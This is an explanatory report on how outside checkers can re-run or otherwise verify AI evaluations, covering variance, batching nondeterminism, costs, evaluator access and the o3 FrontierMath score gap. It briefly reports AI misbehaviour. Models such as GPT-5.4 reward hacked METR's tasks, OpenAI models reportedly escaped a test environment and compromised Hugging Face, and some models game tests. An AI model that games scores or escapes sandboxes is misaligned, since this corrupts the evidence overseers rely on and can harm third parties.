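# Which kinds of AI evaluation an outside checker can re-run, and how to check the rest

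## What it takes to run an AI evaluation again

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that someone runs to support a claim about the system. Developers evaluate their own models and publish the results, usually when they release a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which announced a model released that September, gives a simple example. The company asked the model to cut load times across every page of a web app, and the model succeeded 39 times out of 40.

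The most direct way for an outside checker, meaning a person or body independent of the developer, to check that figure is a rerun. This means carrying out the same test on the same system under the same conditions to see whether the result is the same. For the web app, the checker would need the app, the wording of the request, the software through which the model edited the code, Anthropic's rule for telling a success from a failure, the same version of the model, and enough money for another 40 attempts. This test is fairly easy to rerun. Other evaluations take weeks of expert labour, or depend on volunteers, who would have learned from their first attempt if they took the test again.

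### Four kinds of evaluation

The division into four kinds follows *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's testing body wrote before it took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025.

A question set is a fixed list of questions that a model answers without human help, along with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a set might contain multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. A program compares each answer with a key and reports the percentage correct. Some sets ask open questions, and a second language model often grades the answers using a rubric, written by subject experts, that lists what a good answer must contain.

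In an agent evaluation, the model works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. The institute often uses "capture the flag" challenges, where the agent chooses its own steps to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the agent either produces the flag or doesn't.

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. For example, one group of novices might plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help while another group uses only an internet search engine. Experts then mark both sets of plans. The result is the difference between the groups, so it depends on who the participants were as well as on the model.

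In expert red-teaming, skilled people search freely for ways to make an AI system or its safeguards fail. The institute's experts sometimes follow the steps of a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, and sometimes start with only a goal, such as "make a lot of money". They usually test each scenario only once, so even the original team has no second result to compare with the first.

### What a rerun has to hold fixed

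A model's name is not enough to identify what took the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from a group of government AI bodies, both list the details that evaluators should record. The lists overlap heavily, and a rerun needs nearly everything on them:

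- The model and its settings: the exact version, the amount of reasoning the model may do before answering, the sampling parameters that govern how it picks words, and whether safeguards were on. The company that serves the model matters too, because providers can run the same model with different context lengths or with numerically compressed weights.
- The tasks: the same questions or environments, in the same version, with the same files and tools available.
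- The harness: the software around the model, including prompts, tools, memory and retries. OpenAI found that GPT‑5.5 did better in its simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant context during long runs.
- The scoring rule: what counts as a success, and how the evaluator combines several attempts into one number. A model that gets three tries at each question is taking an easier test than a model that gets one.
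- The budget: how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), attempts and hours the model may use. OpenAI cites a UK hacking evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the top of the range.
- The people, in uplift trials and red-teaming: their expertise, the time they have, their incentives and their access to the internet.

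The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the model's behavior does. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes at a given level of reliability. OpenAI reports that METR's first figure for GPT‑5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut the test's makers did not intend. Discounting those successes lowered the figure to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. The result for the later GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating (METR, 2026). A checker who repeated either test exactly but judged the doubtful successes differently would get a different number.

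OpenAI argues that a claim about what a model can do at its best calls for the strongest credible harness, and a developer's original harness may have been weak. A checker who switches to a better harness may well learn more about the model than one who holds everything fixed, but is no longer re-running the developer's test. The practice of recording all these details is also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

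### Recomputing, re-scoring, re-running and starting a new study

"Checking" a result can mean any of four different things. The web-app test shows how they differ, if we assume that Anthropic kept full records and was willing to share them.

| Check | What the checker does | What the check can uncover |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Adds up the successes on the original score sheet | Slips in arithmetic or reporting |
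| Re-scoring | Takes the 40 saved versions of the app, measures their load times again and tests whether each app still works as before | Grading errors, or a scoring rule that was too lenient |
| Re-running | Gives the same model the same app and the same request another 40 times | A lucky or hand-picked series of attempts, or a difference in set-up that nobody reported |
| New study | Gives the model other apps, perhaps with another harness | Whether the broader claim, that the model is good at speeding up software, holds outside the original test |

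Recomputing and re-scoring take few resources because they don't require running the model again, but they keep any errors from the original run. A new study avoids the original mistakes but can't confirm the original number.

Much outside testing belongs in the last row. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own evaluation report on the model, describes the findings of external testing as consistent with its conclusion on AI research ability. Such agreement supports the conclusion but doesn't show whether a second run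 would reproduce Anthropic's own scores. If the two had disagreed, the difference in tasks would have been one of several possible explanations.

### Six conditions for a rerun

How feasible it is to rerun an AI evaluation depends on access to the model and test material, the money and time required, how much results vary between runs, whether the original conditions still exist, and whether repeating the evaluation is safe and ethical.

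Re-running an evaluation requires access to the model the developer tested, which often differs from the one on sale. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training for a simulated influence campaign. A paying customer cannot repeat those tests, but an evaluator with a special arrangement may be able to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness.

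*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. At Access Level 1, called "black-box", the evaluator can send prompts and read outputs, and gets minimal information about how the developer built and tested the model. At Level 2, "grey-box", the evaluator can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, change how it samples them, and train it further on the evaluator's own data. Level 3, "white-box", adds access to the model's internal computations and to the developer's full internal test reports and transcripts. For a rerun, the information the developer shares may matter as much as the depth of access to the model, because a checker at Level 1 gets only assertions about the developer's internal tests, while a checker at Level 2 gets a detailed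 description of the methods.

Evaluators also need time with the model before release, and they have often had little. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose more than 20 for Level 3. As of January 2026, they knew of no company that had given evaluators that long. In their view, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to repeat their own failed tests, let alone the developer's tests. More time may not be enough if the developer limits access in other ways. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported a complaint from the evaluator Apollo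 Research that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, possibly so much that Apollo could not reach a definitive finding.

Developers decide whether to grant any of this access, and governments increasingly do too. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before other trusted partners get them. US officials completed the framework by its deadline that summer, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites press reports that the White House asked both companies in September to keep their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. That same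 week, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) goes further and calls for giving outside assessors the same access as employees.

A checker needs the test questions to re-run an evaluation, but careful evaluators keep them private because a model that saw the questions during training can score higher than it would on unseen ones. The US standards institute has started an evaluation programme that uses test data models cannot see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The executive order goes further and calls for a classified process for benchmarking hacking ability,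 so nobody without a security clearance will be able to repeat those tests.

The AI Security Institute has given rough time estimates for what it called its ideal process. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks. Someone with less than a week could therefore repeat a question set but little else. Long agent tasks also use so many tokens that computing cost becomes a constraint too.

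Run-to-run variation is the spread of scores when the same system takes the same test several times. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that should make a model always choose its likeliest next word, partly because of the way providers process requests in batches. Chance also affects the count of successes. Suppose the model's true rate of success on the web-app task is exactly 39 in 40 and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that a second series of 40 attempts gives exactly 39 successes is then

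40 × 0.975³⁹ × 0.025 ≈ 0.37,

and the probability of 37 or fewer is about 0.08. A checker who got 37 would have only weak grounds for doubting Anthropic's figure. Without some estimate of the spread, nobody can tell a failed rerun from an ordinary one.

The original model or test set-up may also no longer be available. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication needs continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it, and that a model may change between the outside test and the release. Harnesses also change. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software and a larger set of tasks, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up to keep the scores comparable.

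Finally, repeating a test can do harm. The AI Security Institute considers it too dangerous to test directly whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, so it uses safer proxy tasks. Detailed records of a biological or hacking test may contain hazardous information, and each rerun gives more people access to them. Agents can also escape the testing environment. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models did this and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

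### Other ways to obtain evidence

Financial auditors have a similar problem, since they must assess a company's figures from the outside without redoing a year of bookkeeping. *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, defines seven procedures for this that apply fairly well to AI evaluations.

Reperformance means independently repeating a procedure that company staff originally carried out, and a rerun is the AI equivalent. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic. Inspection means examining records, which for an AI evaluation are mainly transcripts of everything a model wrote, did and received. Re-scoring combines inspection with reperformance, since the checker works from saved records and repeats only the grading.

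Observation means watching other people carry out the procedure, as when an auditor attends a stock count. An outsider could sit in on a red-teaming session. The PCAOB cautions that observation is evidence only about the time it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched. Inquiry means asking people who know. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can't base a conclusion about a company's controls only on what its staff say.

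Confirmation is a direct written reply from another party. It has no obvious counterpart in most AI testing, though a firm that recruited the participants for an uplift trial could supply such a reply. Analytical procedures compare figures with what other information suggests they should be. Evaluators do something similar when they compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, as the International Network recommends.

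The PCAOB also generally treats evidence as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand, and when it comes from an independent source rather than from inside the company. A rerun gives the checker direct and independent evidence, though a checker who works through the developer's own interface still has to trust the developer about which model is answering. The auditor also has to consider how any restrictions on a third party's evidence affect its reliability. The same applies to published outside tests. METR drafted its summary on Opus 5.5 and signed off on the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it in between, and METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish on GPT-5.6 Sol.

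## Automated question sets

Of the four kinds of evaluation, a question set is the easiest to run again, because software does all the work. FrontierMath, a set of more than 300 very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how a run goes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the procedure for each problem:

1. The harness puts the problem into a standard prompt, which sets out the rules, tools and limits, and sends it to the model.
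2. The model reasons, and may run Python code as it goes. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens, but once it reaches 660,000 the harness makes it answer in its next message.
3. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number.
4. The harness runs the function and awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one.

The score is the percentage of problems that earned a point. Multiple-choice sets are simpler still.

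To re-run an automated question set, an outside checker needs the questions, the code that runs the test and an account with the company that serves the model. The questions don't depend on one another, so the program can send many at once, and a set of several hundred can finish in hours. The checker doesn't have to recruit participants or find experts to mark the answers. Epoch AI publishes its code, along with logs of runs on a few sample problems, so a checker can see the settings in use.

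### How much a score moves between runs

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Let p be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. If the answers are independent of one another, then on a fixed set of N questions

variance of the score = Σ p(1 − p) / N²,

where the sum runs over all the questions. Each question is in effect the toss of a weighted coin, which has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent tosses add up, and turning the number of correct answers into a fraction of N divides the total by N². The formula follows from the framework of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which separates the randomness in a model's answers from the luck involved in choosing the questions.

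Suppose a set has 1,000 questions. The model always gets the same result on 900 of them, and the other 100 are coin flips. Only those 100 add to the variance in the number of correct answers, at 0.25 each, or 25 in total. Dividing by 1,000² gives 0.000025, whose square root is 0.005, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Because the developer's run and the checker's run both vary this much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A gap of more than 1.4 points would arise by chance only about one time in 20.

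The error bars that evaluators publish are often wider than this because they also account for the choice of questions. The usual formula for a score s is √(s(1 − s)/N), which gives 1.4 points if the model in the example scored 70%. It treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool and measures the uncertainty in the model's estimated score on the whole pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variation in a model's answers to a given question "prediction noise". Only prediction noise affects a re-run of the same questions. In the example, a two-point gap between the two runs would look unremarkable by the published error bars, but it is nearly three times the standard deviation that the checker should expect.

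The checker can estimate the values of p by asking each question several times. Even without repeated runs, the checker knows that the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5/√N, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. That limit is 1.6 points for 1,000 questions and 7.2 points for 48. Averaging several runs reduces the standard deviation, and four runs halve it.

Two runs can also produce the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two tests of GPT-5 Pro on 48 especially hard problems, one through OpenAI's web app and one through Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. A checker who has the developer's results for each question can therefore learn more from a rerun than one who has only the total score.

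### Why "deterministic" settings still give different answers

A temperature of zero removes only the deliberate randomness. The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

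The order of addition changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software divides up the arithmetic differently for small and large batches to keep the chip busy. An identical batch would give identical output, but a user can't control who else is sending requests. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, the same prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The output diverged from the original at the 58th token in a batch of eight identical prompts, but matched it in the three larger batches. The experiment shows that batching can change an answer, but not how often.

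The effect on scores can be large when the set is small. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points on AIME'24, a contest of 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was about 1 point. Using 32-bit numbers removed the variation on AIME'24 and cut it to about 0.1 points on MATH500. Scores varied more for reasoning models than for the others because reasoning models write long answers, in which an early difference can grow.

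A model's output can be made repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives the same result regardless of how requests are batched, with an average slowdown of about 34%. A checker who runs an open model can switch this on, but a customer of a closed model depends on the provider to do so.

A checker should not set the temperature to zero to reduce noise if the developer used another setting, because the change can also shift the expected score. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly between one third and one. Its expected score is 67% at the ordinary temperature. At zero, the model always answers correctly on questions where its chance was more than half, and the expected score rises to 75%.

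### Costs and shortcuts

Some broad question sets have been expensive to run. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, which put each language model through 42 scenarios. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that this cost $85 to $10,926 for each model reached through a paid service and took 540 to 4,200 hours of chip time for each open model. The total for 30 models was roughly $100,000. A single set usually costs much less. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reports that OpenAI's o3 cost $2.52 per puzzle at medium reasoning effort, or about $300 for a set of 120.

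Researchers have found that much of this spending is unnecessary if the aim is to rank models. Perlitz and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, cut HELM's computation by 100 to 200 times and kept nearly the same order. Their procedure gives every model a short test first, then tests only those near the top more thoroughly. It aims to place each model in the correct tier out of five, from first place alone down to rank 20 and below, so it tolerates mistakes about exact positions in the lower tiers. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cut the general-knowledge test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

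Confirming a ranking of models does not confirm their scores, because an error that moves every score in the same direction can leave the order unchanged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a new version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. All the scores rose in the new version but the models' order stayed similar, so checking only the old ranking would not have revealed the errors.

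A small sample also gives a less precise score. If a model scores 80% on a large set, its score on 100 questions drawn at random will have a standard deviation of about 4 points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a model that scores 60%, but not to tell whether its true score is 80% or 77%. Carefully chosen questions give a more precise estimate than random ones, but they are chosen based on how earlier models answered, and a new model may have different strengths.

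A subset is much more useful when the developer publishes results for each question. The checker can then compare the two runs on the same questions, so it doesn't matter if the subset happened to be easy. Wang gives the example of comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An analyst who compares only the overall scores needs a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance. Matching the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

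Partial reruns are already routine in Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of more than 70 evaluations that the UK's AI Security Institute created with two partner organisations. Volunteers rewrite published tests to run on the institute's software, then check that the new versions reproduce the original results. They run leading models on part of the test and require a match within "+/-5% deviation" of the reference result (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points or a percentage of the score. For a reference score of 40%, the first reading would allow 35% to 45%, and the second only 38% to 42%.

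Contributors use the whole set when they can afford it, but often settle for a random subset costing at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Even the looser reading of the tolerance is quite strict for a small subset. On 100 questions with a true score of 50%, chance alone would put about three in ten correct implementations outside a five-point margin. Larger deviations lead to an investigation, and Abbas and colleagues say such deviations are fairly common because the original authors often leave out details such as the temperature or the exact version of the model service. Contributors also read the logs by hand, which can reveal a broken tool or a model that is gaming the test. They are verifying the test's code, so a developer's claim about a new model needs a separate check.

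### Epoch AI's rerun of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 and announced that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI released a version of o3 to the public the following April. Epoch AI tested that version and published a score of about 10% on 18 April, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*.

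Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for differences from OpenAI's results: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, given the model more computing power while it was answering, or used different questions. OpenAI may have used the 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from the February 2025 version. Crouse adds that the model had also changed, since OpenAI's December figure came from a pre-release version.

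Chance can't explain the gap of about 15 points. If both sets of problems were random draws from the same pool, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores would be about 4 points. A harder newer set could explain only part of the gap. o3 solved 10% of the newer set's 290 problems, or 29. Suppose that the newer set included all of the original 180 problems except the ten that Epoch AI had made public, that all 29 successes were on original problems, and that o3 could also solve the public ten. It would still have solved only 39 of the original 180, or 22%.

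A change in the model and its computing budget seems the likelier main cause, and ARC Prize's tests support this. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the December preview, was tuned for chat and products, and used less computing power. On the first ARC-AGI test, the preview scored 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at its higher one. The public model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

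Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He didn't know how OpenAI got the higher score, but suggested it might have used extreme computing power, tools, the harness or a majority vote over many answers. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. By his account, Epoch AI's result roughly matched OpenAI's lower score, and nobody had rerun the higher one. Epoch AI showed what customers could expect from the released o3, but it couldn't establish whether the higher December score was accurate, because it had neither the model nor the settings that produced it.

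The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's figure of over 32% with a Python tool, compared with 11% in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI again named the harness, computing power and choice of problems as possible causes, and said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

### How often outside scores disagree

Few published results have received even this much checking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where it could compare scores from different organisations, 94 of 181 comparisons (51.9%) differed by more than its 5% threshold. Some of these comparisons are between two outside organisations, and the threshold makes no allowance for chance, so 51.9% is not quite a failure rate for developers'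 claims. The rate was much lower, 7.2%, for the wider group of results that more than one party had reported.

The paper's evidence on missing settings is clearer. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. Outsiders had given 16.6% of the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length, while developers had given none. An outside checker who gets a different score in these cases can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or used a different setting. Differences in the harness and unannounced changes to a model that keeps its name cause the same problem.

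Even the number to be checked can be unclear. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found that the company's score on ARC-AGI-3 had changed from 98.6% in an advance draft to 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize's independent figure was 99.9%, close to the final claim, but only with a particularly powerful set-up. Competitors' scores in the same post changed much more. One for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours that afternoon and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said it always verifies evaluations before publication and that changes between drafts and final versions are normal.

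### Where a cheap rerun fails

Secrecy is the most common obstacle. Only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath's current version are public, so an outsider can see how the test works but can't check a score on the rest. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way for outsiders to use private test sets without risking a leak, so in practice only the owner of the questions can check the results. That owner may have ties to a developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, although The Decoder reports a verbal agreement not to train on them. One safeguard is to withhold some questions from the sponsor too. Of the 48 private problems in the first version of the hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 and Epoch AI withheld 20. A much higher score on the 28 than on the 20 would be suspicious, but with so few questions a small difference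 could be chance.

Other sets have to stay secret because the material is hazardous. For example, the rubric for questions about growing a dangerous virus would help someone grow one. An owner could release old mathematics problems after a few years, but these questions would still be hazardous. A developer can share the set with a few vetted evaluators or publish harmless sample questions. The samples let others test the harness, but without hardware-backed proof of what happened when the full set was run, the public still has to trust whoever ran it.

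When a language model marks the answers, its provider may update or withdraw it, and the same saved answers can then get different marks. Even an unchanged grader's marks may vary, because it is subject to the same rounding effects as the model under test. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) includes AI grading among the practices that wrongly assume the same input always gives the same output. Repeating a test exactly also reproduces any errors in its grading software or questions. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading software had mishandled one FrontierMath problem, and it corrected the scores by grading the saved answers again. A second problem had a faulty question, so Epoch AI could not reuse the saved answers and had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%.

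The version of a model that the developer tested may not be available. Companies retire old models and never sell some versions, such as the o3 preview. Even an available model may fail to return answers. ARC Prize tried the public o3 at high reasoning effort on 100 puzzles and got only 37 answers, 82% of them correct. The score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30%, if all the missing answers were wrong, to 93%, if they were all right. The answers that came back first also tended to be for easier puzzles, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. Epoch AI had a milder problem with Gemini 3 Pro, where 10 of 290 problems still had no answer after at least ten retries and were marked incorrect.

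Safeguards that block certain questions by design can also make an outsider's score differ from the developer's. A developer may test a model on biology or hacking questions with the safeguards off, while an outsider who sends the same questions to the public version gets refusals. If the harness scores each refusal as a wrong answer, the outsider will report a low score even when the underlying model can answer correctly. The outsider can count refusals separately to see how much of the gap they could explain, but eliminating the gap requires access to the version the developer tested.

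## What it costs to re-run long agent tasks

A model often answers an item in a question set with a single reply. An agent makes a long series of calls to the model, and each call normally includes everything that has happened so far. Suppose each step adds c tokens to the transcript. At step k the model reads about kc tokens, so over n steps it reads

c + 2c + … + nc = c·n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million because it rereads the transcript at each step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Providers usually charge less for text the model has just processed, and compaction shortens what it has to reread, but running a long task still costs far more than generating a long answer.

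An agent also needs a computer to work on, and some tasks need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training models. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran their tests on hundreds of virtual machines, which are software-defined computers rented from a cloud company. A single test could take weeks if the agent did one task at a time, but running the tasks in parallel cut this to hours.

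### What the published bills add up to

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton, runs agents built on different companies' models on the same tests. The original study made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine tests for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. It used token prices from 24 September 2025 and models from that period, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

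*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs after it had grown to 242 runs costing about $46,000 in total. A run is one agent taking one whole test once.

| Test | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes reported problems in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the computations in research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
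| GAIA | Answers complex questions using web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

The medians add up to about $800 for one agent on all seven tests. The cost depends heavily on the model and the harness. A single SWE-bench task cost between 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort.

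Tests that involve machine-learning research cost more. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch. Hugging Face puts the model use at about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 for the set. A second model then marks the work against rubrics with 8,316 criteria in total, which costs another $1,320 with o3-mini. Marking with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the test itself. Each attempt also occupies a GPU for 12 hours, which adds about $360 for all 20 papers at an assumed rate of $1.50 per hour. A version that grades only the code, without running it, costs about $4,200, but it doesn't test whether the agent can reproduce a paper's results.

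MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours and one GPU for each of 75 past data-science competitions. At $1.50 per GPU hour, the 1,800 hours cost $2,700. This estimate uses o1-preview, which read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million. Those tokens add about $2,800, bringing one pass through the benchmark to roughly $5,500. A cheaper model would reduce only the token cost.

The models behind these two estimates date from 2024 and early 2025. Princeton University's *HAL* has paused adding models while it studies reliability, but it has a few newer figures, including $87 for a CORE-Bench run with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's account of using that more recent model for practical engineering work, gives a headline cost of less than $6 an hour. If Astra worked for the full 24 hours on each MLE-bench competition, the model use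 would cost up to $10,800, nearly four times o1-preview's share. This is a ceiling, since Astra might finish much sooner, but a rerun with a current model won't necessarily be cheaper.

### How a smaller budget lowers the score

A checker can cut these costs by giving the agent fewer tokens, but this may change the result. In a UK AI Security Institute hacking test cited by OpenAI, the agent had to carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. On a test with 32 steps, a gain of that size could raise the average from 10 completed steps to 16.

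At Opus 4.1's price for input tokens, without a discount for repeated text, five attempts cost at least $750 with the lower limit and $7,500 with the higher one. A checker who could afford only the lower limit might therefore find less ability than the developer did, even if the developer reported its result accurately.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, some of them from the institute, examined how far this applies to other tests. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The models could also revise and resubmit their answers up to 999 times. The researchers combined these results with earlier data from two hacking tests.

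Scores on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual size. Gains were weaker on the other tests in the main experiment. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A rerun with too small a budget may therefore most understate the newest models, which are the ones outsiders most want to check.

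Splitting the money among several short attempts doesn't fully solve the problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent changes its environment as it works. An agent halfway through a long job loses its progress when a new attempt starts from the beginning.

Spending more doesn't always raise the score. In most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, one agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another using GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. A checker with a smaller budget therefore can't apply a standard correction to the score.

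A better solution is for the developer to publish the score at each level of token use, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. A checker who can afford only 10 million tokens per attempt could then compare their result with the developer's score at 10 million. The comparison would be fair only if the agent behaved the same way under both limits. If the harness shows the model its remaining budget, a model with a limit of 100 million tokens may use the first 10 million differently. The checker also couldn't confirm the scores above 10 million tokens, where a dangerous ability may first appear.

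### Engineers, environments and human times

Before HAL had a common harness, setting up one test could take an engineer a week. Old tests depend on old software versions, which can conflict with what a new agent needs. Changes by the model provider can also break agents. When OpenAI removed a setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several agents stopped working until the HAL researchers repaired them. The researchers also spent a significant amount on running one airline agent before discovering that it had access to leaked test data, and they had to discard the results.

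Even METR's experienced team usually needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon evaluation, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in total. These could finish in a day, but equipment breaks and faulty tasks need repair. Software and staff look for reward hacking, several people review the suspicious attempts, and the team checks whether the model had enough tokens.

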